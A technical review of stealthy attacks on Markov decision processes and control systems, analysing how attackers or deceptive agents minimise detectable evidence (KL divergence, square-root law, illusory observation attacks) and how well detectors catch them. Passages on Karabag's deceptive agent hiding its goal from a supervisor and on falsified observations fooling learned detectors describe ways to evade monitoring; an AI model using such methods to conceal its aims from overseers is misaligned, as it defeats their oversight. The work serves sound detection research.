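The agent minimises the KL divergence of its path distribution from the one under the reference policy, while achieving its goal with at least a required probability. The paper's motivating text puts the reference policy's distribution first in the divergence, but its optimisation problem puts the agent's first. To keep the divergence finite, the agent must never leave a closed class of the reference chain, and its expected number of visits to the transient states must be finite. It therefore has to pursue its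 goal before the process settles in a closed class.

Karabag and colleagues justify this measure with Sanov's theorem, a result on the probability of unusual samples. If n independent paths follow the reference policy and K is the agent's minimum divergence, the probability that the required share of paths reach the agent's target by chance is about e^(−nK). When this happens, the paths most probably look like those of the optimal deceptive agent.

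One experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid in which each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The reference policy reaches a red cell with probability 0.00003, but the agent must reach it with probability 0.3. The smallest divergence that achieves this is 2.975 nats. The agent follows the reference policy until it reaches a yellow cell, where it tries to go right instead of left. To the right of that cell, the reference policy leads down towards the red cell, so the agent can follow it again. With a less restrictive reference policy, which reaches the red cell with probability 0.007, the divergence falls to 0.899 nats.

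Most of this evidence is unavoidable, because the difference in the probability of reaching the red cell accounts for 2.51 nats in the first case and 0.88 in the second, whatever route the agent takes. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the small remainder shows that, for any test on a single path, α + β is at least about 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A divergence of nearly 3 nats therefore does not guarantee reliable detection, because much of it comes from the 30% of paths on which the agent succeeds.

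In another experiment, the states are intersections in San Francisco and the reference policy, based on traffic data, imitates average drivers. The agent wants to patrol the intersection with the most crime. Average drivers reach this intersection on 28% of trips, and the agent must reach it on 90%. Karabag and colleagues compared the KL objective with two others based on differences in the expected number of visits. The other two produced paths that were more probable under the reference policy, but the KL objective produced paths more like those of ordinary drivers who happened to reach the intersection equally often.

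This comparison doesn't measure false alarms or missed attacks. The difference between 28% and 90% alone gives at least 0.85 nats of KL divergence per trip, or 85 nats over the 100 trips in each simulation. A supervisor who only counted arrivals at that intersection would easily notice the patrol.

The supervisor wants a reference policy that maximizes the agent's smallest divergence. Unlike the agent's problem, this one is not convex, even if the agent's policy is fixed. *Deception in Supervisory Control*, the later version of the work, proves that finding the best reference policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

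A simpler approach is to choose the reference policy that is least likely to reach the agent's target by accident, which requires solving only a linear program. In a small example by Karabag and colleagues, this policy gives a divergence of 1.22 nats, whereas the best policy gives 1.30. They show that the gap can be arbitrarily large in other cases. On a 4 × 4 grid, however, the linear program did as well as their iterative method, which isn't guaranteed to converge. Both gave 0.150 nats, and at that divergence no test on a single path can get α + β below 0.73.

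### Whether a stationary attack is enough

An attacker can also change the attack over time or make it depend on the earlier record. Santi and colleagues argue that it is enough to consider stationary attacks. They point out that any other attack has the same long-run frequencies of states and actions as some stationary attack, and they claim that these frequencies determine both the average reward and the covertness of the attack.

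The claim about reward is correct. The claim about covertness depends on how one measures it. For KL divergence with the attack first, the convexity of the information rate settles the matter. Let ξ_t be the probabilities of each combination of state, command and executed action at step t, and let I(ξ) be the rate as a function of these probabilities. Then

(1/n) Σ_t I(ξ_t) ≥ I( (1/n) Σ_t ξ_t )

The divergence of the whole record is at least the sum of the terms I(ξ_t), even if the attacker uses the entire past to choose each action. In a long record, the averaged probabilities on the right are those of a stationary attack, apart from an error that shrinks as 1/n. That stationary attack has the same average reward as the original attack, and its information rate is no higher.

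An attacker who alternates long periods of Attack A with equally long periods of normal operation lowers the average reward by 0.060, at an average of 0.0159 nats per step. Keeping the probability of wear constant at 0.146 lowers the reward by the same amount at 0.0081 nats per step, about half as many.

The argument fails for the KL divergence with normal operation as the first distribution, which determines how fast β falls when the operator holds α fixed. Suppose the machine wears with probability 0.01, so it is normally Worn 2% of the time, and the attacker can only replace "repair" with "idle". An attacker who makes this replacement 99% of the time, but only during 10,000 of every 100,000 steps, lowers the average reward by about 0.064. Even if the operator knows the schedule, β falls at only 0.0038 nats per step. The best stationary attack for which β falls at the same rate lowers the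 average reward by 0.025.

This is because the divergence weights each state by how often the normal system visits it. The normal machine is rarely Worn, so Worn gets little weight even if the attack keeps the machine there for long periods. When the attacked system comes first in the divergence, the same intermittent attack has a rate of 0.044 nats per step, compared with 0.0076 for the stationary one. An operator who holds β fixed would therefore find the intermittent attack much easier to detect.

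Stationary attacks are also not enough for an attacker who wants to keep α + β high. The attacker described earlier, who tosses a coin once and attacks only on heads, keeps α + β at 0.5 or more. Any stationary attack with the same expected loss changes the transition matrix, so its α + β falls to zero. The attacker's memory has the same effect as two closed classes, even though the machine is ergodic. The advantage is limited, however, because the attacker does no harm in the half of cases that go undetected.

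### Attacks that fade

An attacker can also weaken the attack over time so that the average evidence per step falls to zero. The attack may still be detectable, because the total evidence can grow without limit. For example, if step t contributes 1/t nats, the total after n steps is about ln n. If it contributes 1/t² nats, however, the total never exceeds 1.65 nats.

Unlimited evidence guarantees detection when it comes from many small changes in an ergodic chain. If the expected log-likelihood ratio is K under attack, it is about −K in normal operation, and the standard deviation is about √(2K) in both cases. As K grows, the gap of 2K between the two means becomes much larger than the standard deviation, so both error probabilities fall to zero. Unlimited evidence did not guarantee detection in the example where 90% of the records came from an unaffected class, because the evidence varied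 too much from one record to another.

As with the small attacks considered earlier, the evidence per step is roughly proportional to the square of the loss. The table shows two fading attacks on the machine:

| Increase in the probability of wear at step t | Evidence after a million steps, in nats | Lost reward after a million steps | Evidence as the record grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/√t | about 0.6 | about 280 | no limit |
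| 0.1/t | below 0.08 | about 2 | stays below 0.08 |

In theory, the operator would eventually detect the attack in the first row, but each tenfold increase in the length of the record adds only about 0.11 nats, so accumulating 4.6 nats would take around 10⁴³ steps. In the second row, α + β stays above 0.8 forever, yet the total loss grows without limit, in proportion to ln n.

### The square-root law

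An attacker who knows the record's length in advance does better by spreading the attack evenly. Suppose the operator receives n independent signals, each with Gaussian noise of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker adds a bias of 1/√n to every signal. Each signal then contributes 1/(2n) nats, so the total is 0.5 nats regardless of n.

The best test adds up the signals. The sum has a standard deviation of √n, and the attack shifts its mean by n × 1/√n = √n, which is one standard deviation. The smallest possible α + β is therefore 0.617 however long the record is, which is twice the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.5.

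| Signals | Bias per signal | Total bias | Smallest α + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.617 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.617 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.617 |

The total bias grows as √n, but the test gets no more accurate. If the attacker instead kept the bias on each signal at 0.01, α + β would be 0.617 after 10,000 signals and less than 0.000001 after 1,000,000.

This is the square-root law of covert communication, in which a sender hides a message in the noise of a channel. The number of bits the sender can hide in n uses of the channel generally grows only as √n. Santi and colleagues describe attacks on control systems as an extension of covert communication, but they do not derive the law for MDPs.

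It carries over to the machine because evidence and loss are related in the same way there. An attacker who can use the harsher setting and "idle" can reduce the total reward by about 0.57√n over n steps while producing 0.5 nats of evidence in total. Over a million steps, the loss is about 570 out of a normal total of 833,000, or 0.07%. As the record gets longer, the total loss keeps growing, but the loss per step approaches zero.

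An attacker who does not know when the record will end can do nearly as well. If the changes shrink as 1/(√t ln t), the total evidence stays finite and the total loss still grows as √n / ln n.

The law does not limit attacks whose harm does not show in the record, or attackers who can divert the system into a worse closed class. In the example of the initial setting, an attack that produced 0.51 nats of evidence caused an expected loss of 0.4n over n steps, which grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

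## Continuous and other general state spaces

Temperatures, positions and prices vary continuously, so a system described by them has infinitely many states. Most of the theory of detection still applies, but several finite-state concepts must be replaced. Tests that count transitions stop working because the system almost never makes exactly the same transition twice. The observed frequencies then have an infinite KL divergence from the distribution under normal operation, so Hoeffding's test would raise an alarm on every record.

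### Ratios of densities

When the next state has a continuous distribution, every exact value has probability zero with or without the attack. The operator therefore divides probability densities instead of probabilities. The general form of this ratio is the Radon–Nikodym derivative, the function ℓ for which

Q(A | s, a) = ∫_A ℓ(s′) P(ds′ | s, a) for every set A of next states

This definition also covers distributions that are partly discrete and partly continuous. For example, a tank may have a positive probability of being exactly empty and otherwise hold any amount. Then ℓ is a ratio of probabilities when the tank is empty and a ratio of densities otherwise.

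The Radon–Nikodym derivative ℓ exists exactly when the attacked kernel is absolutely continuous with respect to the normal one. Each step adds ln ℓ to the log-likelihood ratio, and integrals replace the sums in the KL divergence and the information rate.

Absolute continuity is easier to violate in a continuous state space than in a finite one. Suppose random disturbances affect only a vehicle's velocity, and its position changes at each step by exactly the velocity times the step length. An attacker who shifts the position directly, however slightly, produces a transition that has probability zero in normal operation.

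### A temperature with a hidden bias

Let x be the deviation of a controlled temperature from its target. Under the operator's policy,

x′ = 0.5x + w

where w is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. An attacker alters the heating so that every next state is 0.3 higher. If e = x′ − 0.5x is the operator's prediction error, each step contributes 0.3e − 0.045 nats. The mean of e is 0.3 under attack and 0 in normal operation, so the average contribution is 0.045 nats under attack and −0.045 otherwise. For one false alarm per million steps, the leading-order delay is 13.8/0.045, or about 307 steps.

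The stationary distribution is Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3, and the attack moves its mean from 0 to 0.6. The KL divergence between the two stationary distributions is 0.6²/(2 × 4/3) = 0.135 nats. An operator who treated successive temperatures as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of three and expect to detect the attack in about 102 steps.

The size of the error depends on how strongly each temperature is correlated with the previous one. With a coefficient a instead of 0.5, the factor is (1 + a)/(1 − a), which is 19 for a = 0.9. If a is negative, the temperature tends to overshoot its target at every step, and the same mistake understates the evidence.

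### Returning to sets instead of states

A finite irreducible chain keeps returning to every state, but the temperature has probability zero of returning to any exact value, so the corresponding condition is about returning to sets of states. A chain is Harris recurrent if there is a nonzero measure φ such that, from every starting state, the chain is certain to visit each set A with φ(A) > 0 infinitely often. For the temperature, φ can be length, because it keeps returning to every interval.

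A Harris recurrent chain with a stationary distribution is called positive Harris recurrent. Its stationary distribution is unique, and the long-run average of any quantity with a finite stationary mean converges to that mean from every starting state.

A unique stationary distribution alone does not guarantee this. Suppose that at each step, a workshop with a backlog of n jobs clears them all with probability 1/(n + 1)² and otherwise gains one more. An empty backlog stays empty, so the only stationary distribution puts all its probability there, but a workshop that starts with one job has a 50% chance of never clearing its backlog. An attack that changes only what happens after the backlog clears would have no effect on half of the records from such workshops.

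### Forgetting the starting state

Doeblin's condition requires a distribution φ, a probability λ > 0 and a number of steps l such that

Pˡ(x, A) ≥ λ φ(A) for every starting state x and every set A

where Pˡ gives the distribution after l steps. In every l steps, the system then has a chance of at least λ of drawing its state from φ, regardless of its past. After kl steps, the total variation between its distribution and the stationary one is at most (1 − λ)ᵏ. The two-state machine satisfies the condition with l = 1 and λ = 0.6. For irreducible, aperiodic chains, Doeblin's condition is equivalent to uniform ergodicity.

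The temperature's expected deviation halves at every step, so it takes about 10 steps to fall below 1 from a start of 1,000 and about 1,000 steps from a start of 10³⁰⁰. Because no number of steps is enough for every start, the temperature is not uniformly ergodic. It is only geometrically ergodic, meaning that the total variation after t steps is at most M(x)θᵗ, where θ is below 1 and M(x) can be larger for more distant starting states x.

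Chen and colleagues need uniform ergodicity for their detector, so their linear example has bounded noise, which keeps the state within a bounded region. (Their formula for the size of this region is wrong. For the temperature, with noise between −1 and 1 and a start at 0, it would limit the deviation to 1, but a run of large disturbances can bring it close to 2.)

They also require the noise to be non-singular, which rules out noise from a coin toss. Suppose the next state x′ is x/2 or x/2 + 1/2 with equal probability. The stationary distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, but a system that starts at 0 only reaches fractions whose denominators are powers of 2, a set to which the uniform distribution gives probability zero. The total variation distance between the system's distribution and the stationary one therefore stays at 1. The binary digits of the state also contain all the past tosses,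 so if an attacker biases the coin to 60%, the KL divergence between the stationary distributions is infinite, even though the information rate is only 0.020 nats per step.

Absolute continuity is harder to satisfy when the noise is bounded. If the temperature's noise never exceeds 3 in absolute value, then about once in 470 steps a bias of 0.3 produces a next state that would be impossible without the bias, and the information rate becomes infinite.

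### Which results need which conditions

| Result | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Neyman–Pearson test, Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities | None on long-run behaviour |
| Average evidence converges to the information rate | Positive Harris recurrence under attack and a finite rate |
| Chernoff–Stein lemma with α fixed | Positive Harris recurrence in normal operation and a finite rate with the normal kernel first |
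| Normal approximation to the error probabilities | Geometric ergodicity and a finite moment of order above 2 for the contributions |
| Error bound for the discounted information rate | Uniform ergodicity, aperiodicity and a bounded divergence in every state |
| Guarantees for the detector of Chen and colleagues | Uniform ergodicity before and after the attack begins |

Lai's bound on the detection delay requires the average evidence to converge in a controlled way from every state in which the attack could begin. The temperature is not uniformly ergodic, but the constant bias still meets this requirement because the prediction errors are independent of the temperature.

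If an attacker adds the bias only when x is between −1 and 1, the worst-case delay of CUSUM is infinite. Lorden's worst case includes attacks that begin at any deviation, however large, and the operator gets no evidence until the temperature has returned to that range. The operator can make the delay finite by also raising the alarm whenever the deviation exceeds 10, which happens with probability below 10⁻¹⁷ per step in normal operation.

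Russo and Proutiere state that their proofs for finite systems extend to general state spaces, but they do not give the extended proofs. Their bound on the discounted rate needs particular care because it includes the largest divergence over all states. If an attacker weakens the heating control so that x′ = 0.6x + w, the divergence in state x is 0.005x², which grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

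### The best attack on a linear system

Russo and Proutiere's main example with continuous states is a linear system:

x′ = Ax + B(u + ū) + w

Here x is the state vector, u = Kx is the operator's command, ū is the attacker's addition and w is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The system is stable without the attack. The attacker wants to make the average squared length of x large while keeping the average log-likelihood ratio low, and a weight β sets how much the first goal matters relative to the second.

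If the attack ū is a fixed function of the state, each step provides ½ ūᵀBᵀΣ⁻¹Bū nats of evidence on average, so more noise again means less evidence. Russo and Proutiere show that the best attack of this kind is proportional to the state, so it amplifies the deviations that the operator is trying to correct.

They also show that the problem has a finite solution only for β below some limit β\*. For a single state with coefficient a and noise variance σ², their conditions reduce to

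β\* = (1 − a)²/(2σ²)

which is 0.125 for the temperature. As β approaches this limit, the attack raises the coefficient from 0.5 towards 1, at which point the temperature would no longer settle down. The limit also has a direct meaning for the operator. Along the curve of best attacks, β is the extra evidence that the attacker gives away for each extra unit of mean squared deviation. However much harm the attack already does, the next unit never costs more than 0.125 nats per step.

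In the paper's two-dimensional example, the normal system has eigenvalues of about 0.001 and 0.134, so it corrects deviations quickly. The attack starts after 25 steps. The limit on β is about 0.373, close to the 0.375 that the one-dimensional formula gives for a = 0.134 and unit noise. As β approaches this limit, the eigenvalues approach the boundary of stability, and both the harm and the information rate rise.

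Randomising helps the attacker. Russo and Proutiere prove that a Gaussian ū achieves a better combination of harm and stealth than any fixed function of the state. Its mean follows the same formula as the best non-random attack, and its covariance does not depend on the state. The difference for the temperature is easiest to see at a fixed information rate of 0.045 nats per step:

| Attack | Mean squared deviation |
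|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Constant bias of 0.3 | 1.69 |
| Best non-random attack | 2.02 |
| Best Gaussian attack | 2.26 |

Russo and Proutiere consider only Gaussian attacks because they find the general problem too hard, but if B is invertible, no other distribution does better. The attacker's future gain from the next state x′ is, apart from a constant, a quadratic function g(x′). The best next-state distribution minimises the KL divergence from the distribution without an attack, minus the expected gain. Its density is proportional to e^g(x′) times the density without an attack. This is again Gaussian, with a larger covariance, so the attacker can produce it by adding Gaussian noise. This argument is not in their paper, but it leads to the same formulas.

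### A limit on estimation error

Bai and colleagues had earlier studied a linear system in which the operator sees only noisy measurements. The operator runs a Kalman filter, which estimates the state and predicts the next measurement. In normal operation, the differences between the measurements and their predictions, called innovations, are independent Gaussian variables. An attacker who replaces the commands can reveal the attack by changing the distribution of individual innovations or by making successive innovations depend on each other.

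Bai and colleagues measure harm by the weighted mean squared error of the filter's predictions, and derive an upper limit on the harm an ε-stealthy attack can do. The attacker can do no harm when ε = 0, and the limit grows linearly with ε when ε is large. The attacker can reach the limit if the system is right-invertible, which roughly means that suitable commands can produce any desired sequence of measurements. For other systems, Bai and colleagues give an attack that does less harm than the limit.

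For a single measurement, multiplying the variance of independent innovations by v produces ½(v − 1 − ln v) nats of evidence per step. An attacker limited to 0.045 nats per step can raise the variance by 49%. For a small limit ε, the increase is about 2√ε, so reducing the evidence by a factor of 100 reduces the increase by only a factor of 10, as with the shrinking attacks on finite systems.

### Detection from samples of pairs

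Like Zhang and colleagues' block-based method, Chen and colleagues' detector needs no model and compares recent pairs of consecutive states with reference pairs from normal operation.

Their detector uses a similarity function k, which statisticians also call a kernel, though it has nothing to do with transition probabilities. A common choice is the Gaussian function exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical pairs and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two samples is

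(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

With a suitable k, such as the Gaussian, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

After each step, the operator computes the MMD between the latest r pairs and m reference pairs. Even without an attack it is above zero, because both samples are finite. The operator therefore subtracts an allowance

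c = √((1 + 2κ₁)/m) + √((1 + 2κ₂)/r)

and a further small constant ε. The numbers κ₁ and κ₂ limit how strongly the pairs in each sample depend on earlier ones. (The paper omits the factors of 2 when it defines the detector, but includes them in the result that justifies the allowance.) The operator adds up the remainders as in CUSUM and raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold b.

If both chains satisfy Doeblin's condition, then for large b the mean time to false alarm is at least about

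⅔ exp[4ε(b − α)/α²]

and the mean delay is at most about (b + α)/(D − ε), where D is the MMD between the normal and attacked distributions minus 2c. The constant α is 2(l + 1)/λ, with l and λ from Doeblin's condition for the whole window of recent states. (The two bounds use different values of α, because λ and l depend on the kernel.)

These guarantees are too weak to set a threshold in practice. Old pairs remain in the window until it has completely refilled, so with 20 pairs, l is at least 21 and α at least 44. With ε = 0.1, the formula then requires a threshold of about 69,000 for one false alarm per million steps. The Gaussian MMD never exceeds √2, so the total needs at least about 49,000 steps to reach this threshold. The proof also averages over possible reference samples, but the detector uses the same sample throughout, so an unrepresentative one biases every comparison.

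In their simulation, Chen and colleagues instead adjusted the allowance until the contributions stayed negative during normal operation. The system had four state variables, a largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.95 and truncated Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 in each component. At step 1,000 they either doubled the noise variance or raised the noise mean from 0 to 0.05. In both cases the total began to grow soon after the change, but they do not report average delays or false-alarm rates.

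Ignoring the truncation, an operator who knew both kernels would gain about 0.61 nats per step from the change in variance and 0.05 from the change in mean. At one false alarm per million steps, the leading-order detection delays are 23 and 276 steps, respectively.

### Nonlinear systems in continuous time

*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* extends the analysis to nonlinear systems that run in continuous time. In normal operation, Brownian motion disturbs the system. The attacker adds a drift θ to it, and the KL divergence of the attacked path from the normal one is

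½ E ∫ ‖θ‖² dt

The system runs for a fixed period, so this result requires no stationary distribution.

The attacker maximises the operator's expected cost minus λ times this divergence, where λ now sets the penalty for being conspicuous. The best drift pushes the system in the direction that most rapidly increases the operator's future cost, net of this penalty. The attacker can estimate this drift by simulating the normal system many times and giving exponentially more weight to paths with higher costs. This requires a simulator but no explicit equations for the system.

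Unlike the best attack in discrete time, this one adds no noise. Continuous observation reveals the exact size of the random fluctuations, so a detector is certain to catch any change to it. For example, raising the noise variance by 1% gives the detector only 0.000025 nats of evidence per sample, but that adds up to 0.025 nats per second at a thousand independent samples per second and 25 at a million. The discrete-time formulas are consistent with this result, because the extra variance in the best attack, as a share of the normal variance, shrinks in proportion to the time between samples.

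The paper also lets the controller choose its policy in anticipation of the worst attack. The problem then becomes a zero-sum game, which the same simulation method can solve. The simulations cover a wheeled robot and a car's cruise control, and show that an attacker can covertly steer a system into unsafe regions.

### When the state is only partly visible

Measurement noise reduces the evidence of an attack. If the operator sees the temperature only through a sensor with independent noise of variance 1, the information rate of the constant bias falls from 0.045 to 0.036 nats per step, and the leading-order delay rises from 307 to 384 steps.

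In *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, Zhou and Hu (2026) work out the best attacks on these systems in continuous time. Their detector computes the log-likelihood ratio from the entire path of the innovations. An attack on the state gives the innovations a drift, which depends on the difference between the operator's estimate of the state and the estimate that an observer who knew about the attack would make. Zhou and Hu derive nearly explicit formulas for attacks fixed in advance and for attacks that respond to the measurements. Like the path-integral method, their method covers a fixed period and does not rely on ergodicity.

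Some designs measure detectability at a single moment instead. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) choose the gain of the operator's state estimator, which sets how strongly it reacts to prediction errors. They choose the gain that maximises the KL divergence of one prediction error for the hardest-to-detect sensor bias that does a given amount of harm. At the moment the attack begins, the Kalman filter's gain is the best choice, whichever sensors the attacker controls.

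The gain affects only a detector that ignores the rest of the record. The operator can reconstruct the measurements from the prediction errors of any such estimator, so the full record of errors contains the same evidence whatever the gain. In the temperature example, an operator who always predicts a deviation of 0 gets a divergence of 0.135 nats from a single error, compared with 0.045 for the correct prediction, but the long-run information rate is 0.045 in both cases.

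Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, take a more general approach that allows nonlinear, time-varying systems and any kind of noise. They assume that the normal measurements are ergodic and that their average distribution over time converges. They call an attack asymptotically stealthy if its time-averaged effect on the probability of every event tends to zero. They prove that an attack is asymptotically stealthy exactly when the observed frequencies of measurement sequences of every finite length converge to their normal values.

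The theorem is not correct as stated. Suppose the normal measurements are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the attacker adds 1/√t to measurement t. The frequencies still converge to their normal values, so the theorem classifies the attack as stealthy. But the total evidence grows without limit, and some event defined on the whole infinite record has probability one under the attack and zero without it, so the attack is detectable under the definition. The proof assumes that the boundary of every event has probability zero, which fails for the event that the first measurement is rational. Marelli and colleagues' condition therefore identifies attacks that leave a lasting change in the frequencies of finite sequences, but misses some attacks that fade slowly enough to remain detectable.

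## Falsified observations and hidden states

An attacker can also leave the commands alone and falsify the states that the operator sees. The true state s still follows the normal kernel. The operator receives a report o, drawn from a distribution ν(o | s, past reports and commands), and bases the next command on it. The system carries out that command exactly, but the operator chose it for the reported state rather than the true one.

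Suppose that whenever the machine is Worn, an attacker reports Good with probability 0.5. After a false report, the operator commands "run", which we assume leaves a worn machine Worn. The true probability of leaving Worn falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the average reward falls to 0.714, as under Attack A. But 85.7% of the reports are Good, slightly more than the normal 83.3%, so an operator who computed the reward from the reports would see a small improvement.

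These reports are not a Markov chain. The probability that the next report is Worn depends on how many Good reports have arrived since the last Worn one:

| Good reports since the last Worn report | Next report Worn, under attack | Next report Worn, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.163 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.137 | 0.1 |
| Many | close to 0.1 | 0.1 |

Soon after a Worn report, a Good report may well be false. After a long run of Good reports, it is probably true.

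### The filtering recursion

To compute the probability of such a record under attack, the operator has to average over everything the true state might have been. With N states and n steps there are Nⁿ possible sequences, but a recursion called a filter avoids listing them. It keeps the probability b(s) that the true state is s, given the record so far. After command a and a new report o, it computes

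m(s′) = Σ_s b(s) P(s′ | s, a)

ℓ(o) = Σ_{s′} m(s′) ν(o | s′)

new b(s′) = m(s′) ν(o | s′) / ℓ(o)

The first line predicts the next true state, the second gives the probability of the report, and the third corrects the prediction by Bayes' rule. If the attacker's choices depend on the past, ν in these formulas depends on it too. The step contributes

ln [ ℓ(o) / P(o | previous report, a) ]

to the log-likelihood ratio. The whole history enters through b.

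For the machine, the average contribution under attack is 0.0258 nats per step. An operator who counted only pairs of consecutive reports would get 0.0215, because pairs omit the dependence on older reports. At one false alarm per million steps, the leading-order detection delay is 536 steps with the full history and 644 with pairs. The exact rate is easy to compute here because every Worn report reveals the true state and restarts the filter. In general, the information rate of a process with hidden states has no closed formula.

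### What has to be ergodic

With truthful observations, it was enough for the attacked state chain to be ergodic, but with falsified ones the sequence of reports and commands must be ergodic. This means that the long-run frequency of every finite pattern in the sequence, not just of every pair, converges to a fixed value. The ergodic theorem then gives the record's average log-probability per step under normal operation. The Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem, by which the per-step log-probability of a stationary ergodic sequence converges to a constant, gives the average under attack. The information rate is the difference between these two averages.

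A sufficient condition is that the true state, the report and the attacker's memory together form a finite Markov chain with one closed class. Ergodicity of the true state alone is neither necessary nor sufficient. An attacker could permanently break the machine and report the states of a simulated one, and the reports would still be ergodic. If an attacker instead tosses a coin once and falsifies reports only on heads, the evidence per step can have two possible limits, even if the true state is ergodic in both cases.

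Not knowing the true state when the attack begins matters little, because an operator who starts the filter with equal probabilities for all N states loses at most ln N nats in total.

### A bound on whole records

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) measures the stealth of falsified observations by the KL divergence between whole records of observations and actions with and without the attack. The revised version, published in 2024, defines an attack as ε-illusory if it does the most harm possible while keeping this divergence at or below ε, with normal operation as the first argument. In this order, the divergence limits how fast missed attacks become rare when the operator fixes the false-alarm probability.

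The bound covers everything in the record, including dependence on earlier reports. By Pinsker's inequality, no test on one record can get α + β below 1 − √(ε/2), which is 0.9 for ε = 0.02. The limit ε applies to the total evidence in a record, not to each step, so an operator who watches K independent episodes can collect up to Kε nats.

An attack with ε = 0 is a perfect illusory attack. Zero divergence forces the two error probabilities to sum to 1. Franzmeyer and colleagues state that both equal 1/2, but an operator who never raises the alarm has a false-alarm probability of 0 and a missed-detection probability of 1.

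In the simplest perfect attack, which a watermark cannot expose, the attacker sees the commands, feeds them to a simulated machine and reports the simulated states. If repairing a good machine leaves it Good, the real machine ends up Good only 4/9 of the time, and the average reward falls from 0.833 to 0.444 while the operator sees no evidence of the attack. The earlier bound on harm, H √(I/2), doesn't apply because the reward now depends on a state that the operator never sees.

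Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that perfect attacks are not always possible. If the starting state and every transition are deterministic, only the true sequence of reports is normal for a given sequence of commands.

### The one-step example

The paper illustrates what an attacker gives up by staying stealthy with a system that starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3. The operator sees a report of the starting state, chooses between two actions and receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, after which the episode ends.

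An attacker who always reports the wrong state reverses the reported frequencies, so state 1 appears in 2/3 of the reports and state 2 in 1/3. The perfect attack always reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and reports state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. State 1 then appears in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the reports, which matches its true frequency.

If the right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0, the operator's expected reward is 1 without an attack, 0 under the plain attack and 1/3 under the perfect one, because a third of the reports are still true. Franzmeyer and colleagues give 1/6 for the perfect attack, but that figure requires unequal rewards. For example, the right action could earn 2 in state 1 and 1/2 in state 2, which also averages 1 without an attack.

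With equal rewards, an attacker could reach 1/6 by lying in 75% of the visits to state 2 instead of half. This produces 0.057 nats per episode, about a quarter of the 0.231 nats that the plain attack produces. (The paper's simulation puts the plain attack's divergence at about 0.11, which does not match its stated probabilities.)

Even the plain attack is hard to detect from one episode, because the smallest possible α + β is 2/3. After 21 independent episodes, that minimum falls to 0.11.

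### Three properties to test

The 2022 version of the paper splits the detection problem into three checks: whether the reports are possible states, whether each report has the right distribution given the previous report and action, and whether older history makes any further difference. The operator also needs to check the distribution of the first report, since it contains all the evidence in the one-step example.

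Checking the influence of older history takes the most data, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Yet all the evidence of an attack may be in that older history. Suppose normal reports are independent tosses of a fair coin, coded 0 and 1. An attacker reports 1 with probability 0.9 if the last two reports differ and with probability 0.1 if they are the same. Each of the four possible pairs of consecutive reports still appears a quarter of the time, so an operator who counts pairs finds nothing. An operator who counts triples finds a relative entropy of 0.368 nats per step between the attacker's reports and normal ones.

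### Tests with learned detectors

An exact filter is rarely practical for systems with many continuous variables, so Franzmeyer and colleagues tested detectors that learn the normal dynamics from data. In the 2022 version of their paper, a neural network predicts the next observation, and the detector flags an episode if any prediction error exceeds a threshold. The revised version uses a detector by Haider and colleagues, which scores how badly the observations fit a learned probabilistic model, and feeds the scores into a CUSUM. In both versions, they set the threshold to give false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes.

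The tests covered four simulated control tasks, with 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the illusory attacks by reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the squared difference between each reported observation and the one that a simulator predicted from the previous report and action. For comparison they ran SA-MDP, an attack that takes no account of detection. Both attacks could change each observation by at most 0.2 on a normalised scale. The perfect attack had no such limit, and it mirrored the starting state and then reported observations from a simulation that began there.

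| Task | Measure | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Episodes flagged | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| | Reward | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | −1,205 |
| CartPole | Episodes flagged | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| | Reward | 500 | 9 | 11 | 30 |
| HalfCheetah | Episodes flagged | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% |
| | Reward | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 6 |
| Hopper | Episodes flagged | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
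| | Reward | 958 | −762 | −261 | 679 |

The detector caught almost every SA-MDP attack but did no better than chance against the illusory attacks. In HalfCheetah, it flagged the ε-illusory attack less often than it flagged normal operation, so the falsified observations fitted the learned model better than genuine ones did. A detector that also flagged unusually low scores might catch some of these attacks.

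The result for the perfect attack follows from the theory, but the result for the ε-illusory attacks depends on the detector. In the standard versions of these four tasks, only the starting state is random, so an operator with the same simulator as the attacker could treat any report that differed from the simulator's prediction as proof of an attack. The ε-illusory attacks escaped detection because the learned model has errors and because their training penalised the same kind of one-step misfit that the detector measures. The experiment doesn't show that their divergence over whole records was small.

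### The human study

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate students an introductory video of normal operation, then asked them whether the system in each of a series of short clips was the same. Each student saw 18 Pendulum clips of 100 frames and 24 CartPole clips of 10 frames, with six clips of each kind per task. The CartPole clips included a second size-limited attack, MNP.

| Kind of clip | Judged different |
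|---|---|
| No attack | 34.2% |
| ε-illusory | 32.4% |
| SA-MDP | 81.4% |
| MNP (CartPole only) | 83.3% |

For the illusory attack, α + β is 0.342 + 0.676 = 1.02, no better than guessing. For SA-MDP it is 0.53.

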